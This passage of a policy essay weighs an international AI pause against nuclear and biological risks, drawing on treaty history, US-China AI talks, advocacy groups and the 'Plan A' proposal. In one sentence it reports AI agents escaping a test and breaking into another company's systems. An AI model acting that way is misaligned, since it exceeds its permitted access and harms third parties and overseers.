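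A simple formula shows what the target requires. If a cheating project multiplies its effective computation by G each year, and a dangerous model needs R times as much as the best permitted one, the breakout time is

B = ln R / ln G.

Suppose R is 30. A project that kept up the recent pace of tenfold a year would break out in about 1.5 years. If controls stopped it from adding chips and its algorithms improved threefold a year, it would need 3.1 years. But stronger models also speed up research, and if they doubled the project's pace halfway through, it would need only 2.3 years.

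Regulators could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or fewer chips. They could also change the limits later. If someone leaked a much better algorithm, an international authority might order companies to delete the weights of their strongest models. If someone released a model above the limit, the authority could reduce the number of chips each organisation may hold.

Meeting the target of a three-year breakout time now would mean giving up existing models. The proposal assumes that AI could be one to two years from full self-improvement, and suggests destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Open models, which are six to eight months behind, would stay in circulation. Going back to their level would give a breakout time of about 1.5 to 2.7 years at the current pace, so governments would still need tight limits on chips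 to reach three years.

The biological half of the definition is harder to apply because experts disagree about how much today's models help an attacker. But it would address pandemic risk more directly than a limit on computation alone.

A breakout time of two or three years may not be long enough to detect a violation, settle the dispute and stop the project. With Natanz, the first sanctions alone took more than four years. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Iran then enriched more uranium, and its breakout time fell to weeks or less. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites, and a wider US war with Iran followed. The proposal attributes the deal's failure to politics rather than design. That is a fair defence of the design, but an AI treaty would depend just as much on politics.

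### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, shows what can happen when a treaty has no inspectors. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but its permanent staff is a handful of officials in Geneva. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty but violated it with a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

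In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected the cause within a year, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and no inspector had the right to check. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the leak in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist who defected that year, said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating as well. Inspectors might have exposed the Soviet programme and weakened a belief that helped justify it.

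Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated for years over an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Inspectors would be more likely to miss illicit work on pathogens than a frontier AI training run, because a few flasks in an ordinary laboratory can hold the start of a biological weapon, while a training run fills a large building. AI companies would also fear that inspections would expose their secrets.

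The Biological Weapons Convention lets members complain to the UN Security Council, but this has not settled disputes. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a biological weapons programme and asked the council to investigate, but only China voted with it. Members of an AI treaty that relied on the same council could expect similar accusations, including some that the accuser did not believe.

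An AI moratorium would do little to repair the Biological Weapons Convention directly. It might help indirectly if governments got used to intrusive inspections under the moratorium and then accepted them for laboratories. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. A moratorium that left current models and narrow AI in use would not prevent such a system, but governments would still have to agree on what information it could access.

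### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No AI treaty with inspections is under negotiation, but the United States and China have begun talks on AI. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Officials had held the first round shortly before, as part of trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing and managing crises between their armed forces (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

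The US-China incident channel could lower nuclear risk. If American AI agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Chinese officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack. A quick, honest call could prevent retaliation. But the White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it was unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

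A channel also fails if nobody answers. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The new memorandum would be more useful if it required officials to respond within a set time.

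Before the November round, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The main result he announced afterwards was the commitment to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. According to The Korea Times, Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Neither government has announced a limit on AI development or a common testing standard.

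An enforceable moratorium would need far more than this, including an international inspectorate, which would be hard to reconcile with the White House's position. Stan quotes Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

The talks could also end over something unrelated to AI. China and the United States last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China declined to continue because the United States was sending arms to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The United States similarly broke off a nuclear dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen. If a moratorium depended on regular talks between Chinese and American officials, a crisis over Taiwan could disrupt AI inspections while also making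 nuclear war more likely.

### Using trade to get an agreement

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get an agreement under which both countries slow down.

The naval treaties between the world wars support the first part of the argument. In 1922 Japan accepted a limit of three tonnes of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Many Japanese officers resented it, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty. While the limits lasted, the navies competed in cruisers, which the ratio did not cover. A pause in frontier AI could similarly push rivals to build more drones or missiles.

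Advanced chips are the most obvious way for the United States to put pressure on China, and it tightened its controls on them in the week of the Shenzhen summit. But a threat to withhold chips works only if China still wants them. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy, because China was trying to build its own. China can also retaliate. It restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027 (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

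Pressure of this kind can increase the risk of war. In 1941 the United States cut off most of Japan's oil to make it withdraw from China, and Japan's leaders decided to attack before their reserves ran out. China needs chips less urgently than Japan needed oil, and it makes some of its own. Still, a government that expected to fall further behind every year might decide to fight now rather than later. The pressure would be less dangerous if the United States said exactly what China had to do to end it, and accepted limits on its own companies in the same agreement.

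### Whether an AI treaty would crowd out other talks

Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, argue that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü ran the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban. That organisation is one of the best examples of managing such a risk. By 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that its members had declared, but Syria had hidden part of its arsenal and used sarin again in 2017. Rivals can also cooperate on one danger without being honest about another. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox while Soviet scientists were turning the virus into a weapon.

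One arms control agreement can make the next easier. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and, with Britain, banned most nuclear tests in 1963. Five years later they signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspectors into missile bases and factories, and negotiators adapted its methods for the START treaty of 1991. An AI agreement with working inspections might also make nuclear talks easier, particularly with China, which has never accepted inspections of its nuclear forces.

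Linking agreements can also block them. In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev refused to conclude a missile deal unless Ronald Reagan limited his missile-defence programme. Gorbachev dropped the condition in February 1987, and they signed the treaty that December. The end of one agreement can also lead to the end of another. In June 2002, the day after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. If governments tied nuclear limits to an AI moratorium, they might lose both if either failed.

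Negotiators originally discussed chemical and biological weapons together. Separating them allowed a faster agreement on the Biological Weapons Convention, in 1972, but the treaty had no inspections and its members have still not added them. The chemical treaty took until 1993 but included inspections.

Leaders have limited time to negotiate over both AI and nuclear weapons. Ng reports that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen lasted an hour, in which they also discussed trade, Iran and Taiwan. The two sets of talks compete less for the time of lower-level officials, since the US Treasury leads the AI talks and other departments normally handle nuclear negotiations. A formal AI treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. To win approval of New START in 2010, Barack Obama promised about $85 billion for the nuclear weapons complex over ten years. Senators could ask for similar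 concessions on an AI treaty, and some of those might make nuclear arms control harder.

China would be negotiating from a weaker position in both fields, since its nuclear arsenal is also the smaller one. Trump said in November that China had asked him to give up 2,000 weapons in return for stopping its build-up, according to the Arms Control Association. That suggests the United States could cut its arsenal in exchange for China accepting limits on AI. But the nuclear cuts would take years to negotiate, and the 1986 deadlock shows the risk of making an AI pause wait for them. Governments could start with separate agreements that share some inspectors, laboratories and crisis channels, so that progress on one would help the other but neither would depend on the other.

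## Organisations that work on AI, nuclear and biological risk together

Among the organisations that work on several existential risks, the Future of Life Institute and the Existential Risk Observatory want governments to halt or pause dangerous AI development. The others mostly warn about AI and ask for rules. None of them appears to have published a plan for reducing nuclear and biological risk during a long moratorium.

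### The Future of Life Institute

Since its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, the institute has made more immediate demands. In September 2026 its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, asked every country to license AI companies. A company would have to guarantee that a system was safe and controllable before building it and again before releasing it. Countries would exclude companies that could not meet basic safety requirements. Aguirre also wanted criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly AI that improves itself. A government could do this without waiting for a treaty. If no company could give the guarantee, licensing would amount to a moratorium in that country.

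The institute has far more money than most groups in this field. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants and $5.8 million on media and outreach. It spent about $17 million in 2024. It breaks down its spending by type of cost, not by field, so outsiders cannot work out how much went to nuclear or biological work. The share is probably small. The institute's *2025 Grants* highlights eight grants to other institutions, seven for work on AI and one to support hopeful visions of future technology in general. The list leaves out grants made through open competitions.

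In an earlier competition, in 2022, the Future of Life Institute offered at least $3 million for research on the consequences of nuclear war. Its *Nuclear War Research* describes the ten projects it chose. One team proposed to simulate how fire would spread through a bombed city and how high the smoke would rise, which Alan Robock and the Los Alamos researchers disagree about. Another planned to estimate how badly chlorine and bromine from burning plastics would damage the ozone layer. The scientists who estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people proposed to refine their work by using several climate and crop models instead of one of each.

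These projects could improve estimates of how many people would survive a nuclear war. They would do less to prevent one, because the institute asked for research on the consequences of nuclear war, not on ways to reduce the danger. Spread over three years, $3 million is about 2% of what the institute spent in 2025 alone.

The institute also opposes new nuclear weapons and nuclear tests, wants governments to take missiles off hair-trigger alert, and rejects the use of AI in nuclear weapons controls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Nuclear Weapons*. But the newest articles listed there date from 2019. Its *Biotechnology* covers laboratory leaks and research that makes pathogens more dangerous, yet everything listed there from 2023 onwards is about AI. Only three of the 33 projects in its *Our work* mention nuclear or biological dangers, and all three also involve AI. In 2022 the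 institute listed nuclear war, biological risk and biodiversity among its concerns, but it now calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* explains how AI could add to chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. AI could help people design chemical weapons that are not on any government's watch-list, or give more people the knowledge to make a pathogen. It could also make nuclear arsenals easier to find or hack, and spread false information during a crisis. These are reasons to hold AI back, but they concern only the nuclear and biological risk that AI adds. The institute does not explain what should be done about the rest during a prohibition.

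### "Converging Risks"

The Federation of American Scientists started with nuclear weapons and later took up AI. Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded it in 1945, and it still tracks the world's nuclear arsenals. In September 2024 it announced a $1.5 million grant from the Future of Life Institute for an 18-month project on how AI affects nuclear, biological, cyber and military risk (Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024)). More than 300 people took part in the project's workshops, which led to "Converging Risks" in May 2026.

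The Federation of American Scientists describes three views of AI's future. On the "mirage" view, AI is overhyped, and the main dangers are fraud, wasted money and premature use. On the "normal technology" view, AI is powerful but manageable. On the "autonomous power" view, AI may lead to systems people cannot control. The federation looks for policies that would be useful in more than one of these futures, but concentrates on the second and third.

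The federation treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. If governments cut each factor by 20%, total risk would fall by about half, because 0.8^3 is 0.51. Several modest measures can therefore achieve as much as one large one. The federation acknowledges that the formula works less well for highly autonomous AI, because poor oversight (a vulnerability) could turn the AI itself into the threat.

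The federation recommends more technical expertise in government, better testing of AI, stronger security for models, and careful controls on AI in nuclear and military systems. It also recommends delaying broad access to capabilities that favour attackers, and preparing public health and crisis communication plans for when prevention fails. These recommendations do not include a general pause.

None of the three views describes a world where governments deliberately hold AI back for decades. Most of the policies would still help then, since public health plans do not depend on new models and armed forces would still be using existing ones, but tests for new AI capabilities would matter less. The Federation of American Scientists accepted money from a group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, but states that its report does not necessarily reflect the funder's positions.

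### Who else wants a pause

The Existential Risk Observatory is a small Dutch nonprofit. In 2023 its director, Otto Barten, and PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, wrote an article in favour of an AI pause. They described the Observatory as working to reduce existential risk in general. In a later appeal for funds, Barten described its work as reducing existential risk from AI. At that point the Observatory had enough money left for about five months.

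The Existential Risk Observatory proposes a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", under which countries would pause AI development when government AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable (*New AI safety treaty paper out!*). Narrow AI would stay legal. In a 2024 article for TIME, the Observatory suggested that companies could develop more general models if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002% a year, a limit it took from nuclear reactors.

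That limit is about 40 times lower than the non-AI hazard rate implied by Toby Ord's estimates, and four times lower than the superforecasters' rate. A rule this strict could block an AI that would reduce total risk, such as one that added 0.01% risk a year but removed 0.05% by preventing pandemics. The Observatory offered the number only as an illustration, but a treaty would need a way to handle such cases.

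The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, call AI an existential threat but do not ask for a pause. The Elders' *Artificial Intelligence* calls for a global body to set norms, legal frameworks enforced by governments, and a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In February 2024 The Elders and the Future of Life Institute published a joint letter on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. They asked world leaders to restart nuclear arms control talks, conclude a pandemic treaty and begin building global governance for AI. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, though there is no evidence that the letter helped. In July 2026 two Elders, Juan Manuel Santos and Denis Mukwege, signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons at the Vatican (The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026)).

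The Elders group these dangers together because they think the dangers share a cause, which is that leaders put short-term interests ahead of long-term ones. This is a reason to work on all of them, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do when reducing one danger prolongs another.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is a magazine and website that Manhattan Project scientists started in 1945. It covers nuclear risk, climate change, biological threats and AI, and each year its experts set the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself. In January 2026 they set it at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. According to the Bulletin's *2025 Annual Report*, they called for limits on nuclear arsenals, multilateral agreements on biological threats and international guidelines on AI, which fall well short of a pause. The Clock combines every danger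 into one number, so it doesn't show whether these experts would accept more years of nuclear danger in return for safer AI.

The Bulletin had revenue of $3.5 million in its 2025 financial year, a thirteenth of what the Future of Life Institute spent in calendar 2025. The institute has given it $315,975 for articles on how AI developers gain political and military influence (Future of Life Institute's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025)). The two organisations' views on AI are therefore not wholly independent evidence, though the grant was for journalism, not a position on a pause.

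The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American research group, has come closest to analysing the trade-off. In a 2014 paper, its director, Seth Baum, described a "great downside dilemma", the choice between using a technology that might destroy civilisation and living without its benefits. Baum argued that the right choice depends partly on what human life would be like without the technology, including the other dangers people would face. GCRI does not appear to have endorsed an AI pause. It has few people to develop this work and, according to its *2024 Annual Report*, ended that year with its smallest team ever.

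### Groups that campaign on AI alone

MIRI, PauseAI and the UK-based group ControlAI campaign to stop superintelligence and have no comparable programmes on nuclear weapons or pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this focus in *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?* They do not want people to ignore nuclear war or bioterrorism, but they argue that investors are not putting tens of billions of dollars into making superviruses and private companies are not competing to build bigger nuclear weapons. They compare AI to a nuclear power plant that becomes more profitable as its uranium is enriched, but ignites the atmosphere at some unknown level of enrichment.

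The comparison explains why AI might deserve most of the effort while companies are racing. It applies less well once a ban has stopped the race, because no one could then legally pursue superintelligence for the profits that make AI unusual. Yudkowsky and Soares also want an inclusive coalition, so a group can campaign on AI alone and still cooperate with people who care more about other issues.

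### Joint campaigns and single-issue campaigns

One argument for working on the dangers together is that people who know how nuclear inspections work can help design inspections for AI. The Future of Life Institute pointed to the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons as models (*FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps*, 2023). The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, so experts on it could at least warn AI negotiators about signing an agreement without them. An organisation with a long record on nuclear weapons may also persuade officials who distrust AI campaigners.

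Work on other risks may be worth more if an AI campaign succeeds than if it fails, although it is sometimes described as a hedge against failure. Suppose a policy halves a background risk of 0.1% a year. If a superintelligence arrives in two years and either ends the other dangers or kills everyone, the policy will have prevented about 0.1 percentage points of risk. If a moratorium holds for twenty years, the policy will prevent about one percentage point. A group that expects to win a moratorium therefore has more reason to work on nuclear and biological risk than one that expects to lose.

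The case for a single focus is partly practical. Staff who spend the week on wastewater testing have less time to brief legislators about AI. Funding also favours AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) examined 89 organisations supported by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major donor in this field, and found that 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biological risk. A campaign with one demand is also easier to explain, and advocates of a pause who dwell on the danger of waiting may give their opponents the best argument against it.

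The signature counts on the Future of Life Institute's open letters are some evidence of what attracts support. The counts come from the institute itself, including its nuclear pages.

| Letter | Subject | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | AI | 134,015 |
| UN ban on nuclear weapons, 2018 | Nuclear weapons | 3,789 |
| Long-view leadership, 2024 | Climate, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI | 2,672 |
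| Against reckless nuclear escalation, 2022 | Nuclear weapons | 998 |

The AI statement has about 50 times as many signatures as the joint letter, although the Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) puts the joint letter's total at nearly 4,000. Neither of the letters on nuclear weapons alone came near the AI statement's total, so a single focus does not explain the gap. The AI statement came out when public interest in AI was much higher, and celebrities promoted it. Signatories of the 2018 letter also signed as scientists, so the counts cover different groups of people.

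Polls do not settle the matter either. PauseAI cites surveys in which 64% to 69% of Americans supported a pause, while Barten measured awareness of existential risk from AI at around 15% of the US public. Both can be right, since people may support a pause for other reasons, but neither result compares a message about AI alone with one that includes other dangers. The closest experiments are by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who reported in 2025 on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk from AI did not make participants less worried about its immediate harms. This suggests that concern about one danger need not reduce concern about another, although both dangers in the experiments came from AI.

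The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s is a useful precedent because it also asked for a pause. It demanded only that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the next year. The superpowers never adopted the freeze, but the movement probably helped push Ronald Reagan towards arms control.

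Campaigners can also get some of the benefit of a joint message without running joint programmes. In 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety calling for extinction risk from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison showed how serious the signatories thought the danger was, but it didn't commit anyone to work on pandemics or nuclear weapons.

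### Plans for the years after a pause begins

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by ControlAI's director Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets out the most detailed timetable of any campaign group's plan. It proposes forbidding superintelligence for 20 years, using that time to build international institutions that keep the ban stable, and then developing transformative AI under human control. MIRI's draft treaty similarly covers research during the halt and conditions for ending it. Neither plan includes a programme to reduce nuclear or biological risk in the meantime.

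The Federation of American Scientists, The Elders and the Bulletin, which have broader remits, all recommend measures that would make a long delay safer, such as arms control and pandemic preparation, but they do not connect them to a moratorium. The Future of Life Institute has the money and contacts to combine such measures with plans for a moratorium. But neither of its conditions for lifting the prohibition, scientific consensus and public support, depends on how much nuclear or biological danger builds up during the delay.

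## How advocates of a pause could plan for the other risks

Advocates of a pause can reduce much of the danger of waiting without weakening their campaign. They could pursue most measures against nuclear and biological risks at the same time as an AI agreement but separately from it, and first fund defences that work within a few years. Deciding when the pause should end is harder than either of these steps.

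### When a pause should end

A fixed end date is easy to check and makes it harder for a pause to become permanent, but AI may still be unsafe when the date comes. A safety test avoids that problem, but researchers may never meet it, and governments can argue about whether they have.

A fixed end date and a risk threshold can each end a pause at the wrong time. Suppose a treaty ends in 2047, when experts put the risk from launching a superintelligence at 8% and expect it to fall by a tenth each year. Waiting one more year would cut AI risk by 0.8 percentage points and add about 0.1 points of background risk, so governments should keep waiting. Now suppose a treaty lasts until AI risk is below 0.2%, and the risk has reached 0.5% and is falling by a tenth each year. Another year would cut AI risk by only 0.05 points, about half the background risk it would add, so waiting to reach the threshold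 would do more harm than good.

Governments could instead review the pause every few years and compare the two risks each time, but they would need a rule for what happens if they disagree. If the United States and China each have an independent 80% chance of wanting to extend the pause, and an extension needs both votes, the pause has a 36% chance of ending at that review. If ending it needs both votes, the chance is 4%. The default may therefore matter more than the wording of the test. Advocates who fear an early end should want the pause to continue by default, while those who fear a permanent ban should want it to lapse by default.

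The AI Futures Project's Plan A has no fixed rule for settling disagreements between the United States and China. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, cites a scene set in 2031 in which a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents settle the matter through bargaining and threats. The critic doubts that either country would give its rival that much power over its economy without a better procedure. Kokotajlo replied that even this arrangement would be better than the present one, and that he would welcome a better proposal.

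A rise in background risk should shorten a pause only if the rise is likely to last and advanced AI could reduce the danger in time. A crisis over Taiwan might make nuclear war much more likely for a few months, but superintelligence could not arrive soon enough to help, and restarting the AI race would probably make the crisis worse. If cheap DNA machines let many more people make engineered viruses, however, background risk might rise from 0.1% to 0.5% a year for decades. In Binder's example, that would cut the best wait from 30 years to about 14. The same rise from mirror bacteria would be a weaker reason to hurry, because advanced AI might be unable to protect ecosystems from them.

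The agreement's fragility is probably a stronger reason than background risk to keep a pause short. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years, or about 7% a year. If a collapse lowered humanity's chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points, each year of the pause would lower that chance by about 0.7 points, seven times as much as a background risk of 0.1% a year. The 50% is a guess about a kind of agreement that nobody has tried. But Alexander reaches a similar view on Astral Codex Ten, writing that background risk alone would justify a slightly longer delay than Plan A's other limits allow.

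Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would lengthen the pause if alignment research were going badly, society were in turmoil, or the agreement looked stable. He would shorten it if the agreement were about to collapse, or if several independent lines of evidence showed that AI was aligned. He did not mention nuclear or biological danger in that answer. An advocate could add these dangers to the list, but would need to say how governments should measure them.

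One way is to agree on warning signs in advance, as Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has suggested for starting a slowdown. People who disagree about the speed of AI progress would settle now on triggers, such as unemployment above 25% or an extreme pandemic, that would make everyone more open to a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, because people have often rushed past lines they once considered obvious.

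Triggers for ending a pause would face the same problem. Governments would be more likely to honour a trigger that only required them to hold a review. The Federation of American Scientists recommends asking of any AI policy whether evidence that could change it will arrive in time to change course. That is a reason to publish yearly estimates of AI, nuclear and biological risk from the start of a pause, so that reviewers can see trends.

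Some advocates would rather make a pause hard to end. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a commenter proposed destroying the most advanced chip factories and the equipment for building them. The commenter guessed that developers would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train cutting-edge models again, which would make a collapse of the agreement much less dangerous. One of the plan's creators replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would give a secret project with 100,000 chips a larger advantage over everyone else. Governments also could not shorten the pause if background risk rose. The proposal therefore suits people who worry far more about AI than about anything else, or who, like the commenter, expect the world to become more peaceful during a long delay.

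### Which AI to keep in use

The uses of AI that are easiest to justify are those that would still help if attackers had the same tools, such as checking DNA orders or looking for false alarms in missile-warning data. Software that finds mobile missile launchers doesn't meet this test. A treaty could reserve it for joint inspection teams, though each country would probably keep its own version.

Much of the work of reducing other risks needs no new frontier model. According to *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, SecureBio's wastewater sequencing system has processed more than a trillion fragments of genetic material and can now distinguish harmless traces of biotechnology, such as those from vaccine manufacturing, from signs of an engineered pathogen. A moratorium on frontier training could leave such systems unrestricted.

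Existing general models could also keep helping to defend against biological threats. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes trusted partnerships in which life-science organisations use the company's AI to strengthen biological resilience. OpenAI has a commercial interest in such partnerships, but regulators could let them continue during a moratorium and limit access to vetted users.

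A new training method could make it easier to keep dangerous knowledge from the public while leaving it available to researchers who need it. Anthropic and the company AE Studio developed a way to store a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject in a separate part of the network, which developers can then remove. They tested it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and some programming skills. *Five Things* reports that the method restricted the chosen knowledge about as well as filtering it out of the training data, and that attackers had more difficulty restoring the knowledge than they did with an earlier method of making models forget. A vaccine laboratory could use the complete model while the public used one without virology.

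But developers have to build in the separate parts during training, so a strict limit on training would stop them from remaking today's largest models in this safer form. A treaty could allow such retraining if inspectors confirmed that the new model was no more capable than the old one.

Exemptions for AI safety research may matter even more. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a well-executed ten-year Plan A a 95% chance of leading to a great future. It puts the chance at 50% for a ten-year slowdown that relies on harsh limits on computation, with no exemption for safety research, and 20% for no slowdown. These are the guesses of someone who helped write the plan, but they imply that what people do during a pause could matter about as much as whether there is one.

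### Which nuclear and biological measures to attach

Adding demands to an AI agreement makes it more useful if it passes but may make it less likely to pass. Suppose a twenty-year moratorium has a 20% chance of adoption and would cut existential risk from AI by 5 percentage points, and that adding a nuclear commitment would cut background risk by 0.4 points over the same period. Including the commitment is worthwhile only if the chance of adoption stays above 18.5% (0.20 × 5/5.4), a drop of at most 1.5 percentage points.

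Someone who thinks the moratorium would cut AI risk by 50 points can accept a loss of less than 0.2 points. This is the strongest argument for a campaign with a single message, and it gives the people most worried about AI the most reason to resist a broader agenda. But it applies only to demands within the agreement. A separate law on DNA screening does not need Chinese approval, and a different organisation can campaign for it.

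The table suggests how to divide the measures.

| Measure | Where to put it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No AI may order a nuclear launch | In the AI agreement | It limits AI directly, and existing US–Chinese commitments come close to it |
| Rapid calls about AI incidents that affect nuclear forces | In the AI agreement | Officials will already need a channel for AI incidents |
| Failsafe reviews and a crisis network for all nuclear-armed states | Separate, at the same time | They should survive if the AI agreement collapses |
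| Compulsory screening of DNA orders | National laws, starting now | Governments can act without waiting for their rivals |
| A ban on creating mirror organisms | Separate international agreement | It has scientific support and little commercial opposition |
| Cuts in nuclear arsenals | Separate, probably later | Negotiations could take years and delay the AI agreement |

DNA screening is a particularly good choice for pause advocates because AI companies support it too. *Five Things* mentions that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening. Campaigners who want to stop these companies' main work could cooperate with them on screening.

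Advocates could also ask for an AI agreement to include money for the other risks, without adding new obligations on weapons. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that under Plan A, governments would auction permits for scarce computing and robot capacity and pay the proceeds to citizens. Setting aside 1% of such proceeds for pandemic defence would give it a steady income that did not depend on annual budgets. An open-ended halt would create fewer permits to sell, so its advocates would need another source of money.

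### What Plan A says about weapons of mass destruction

According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's creators considered the danger of delaying AI for too long, but left the trade-off with nuclear war, engineered pandemics and mirror life out of the main text. The plan addresses these threats in other ways, and its measures against nuclear war are better than those against pathogens.

Kokotajlo ranks misuse by terrorists last among the five main problems that superintelligence would create. He thinks it is mostly manageable, except that biological attackers may have an advantage over defenders. He proposes investing heavily in defences, training AI to refuse dangerous requests, and keeping model weights private so that users cannot remove the refusals. He suggested in his interview with 80,000 Hours that this answer was perhaps less satisfying than his answers to the other four problems.

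Defences should be affordable. Plan A devotes a small part of its rapidly growing economy to them, and the US economy already produces about $30 trillion a year. Just 0.1% of that is $30 billion, several times the cost of compulsory screening, respirators for essential workers and wastewater sequencing. But officials would still have to spend the money, and factories make the equipment, before attackers got much stronger AI.

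Keeping model weights private offers less protection than it seems to. Kokotajlo wants AI companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", Axios reported. But someone could apply the published methods to models that people have already downloaded, as a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that secret projects could use about 38% of all progress under full research transparency, 24% if auditors filtered what became public, and 7% under strict secrecy. A terrorist group could use much less than a government's secret project, but openness would still help people who want to misuse AI as well as outsiders who want to check whether it is safe. Plan A could reduce this conflict by keeping methods for training on pathogen data secret and publishing the rest.

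Plan A would also confine AI-assisted industrial growth to special economic zones that all participating countries monitor. Alexander explains that technology for curing cancer might otherwise help someone make bioweapons or mirror life. Monitoring should work fairly well for large factories and automated laboratories, but much less well for small groups working elsewhere.

The plan is stronger on great-power war. Kokotajlo expects countries to feel less threatened if they can all catch up in AI. He also expects that with each year that passes, they would lose more by abandoning the agreement. Unequal growth could still cause an arms race. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%, so after ten years the American economy is about nine times larger relative to China's than it was at the start. The plan's limits on growth would help prevent this.

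To discourage cheating, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, near China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each country could destroy its own computers as it withdrew, to keep its rival from seizing them. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that these sites would be valuable but vulnerable, unlike nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike, and could tempt governments to attack first or destroy them in a false alarm.

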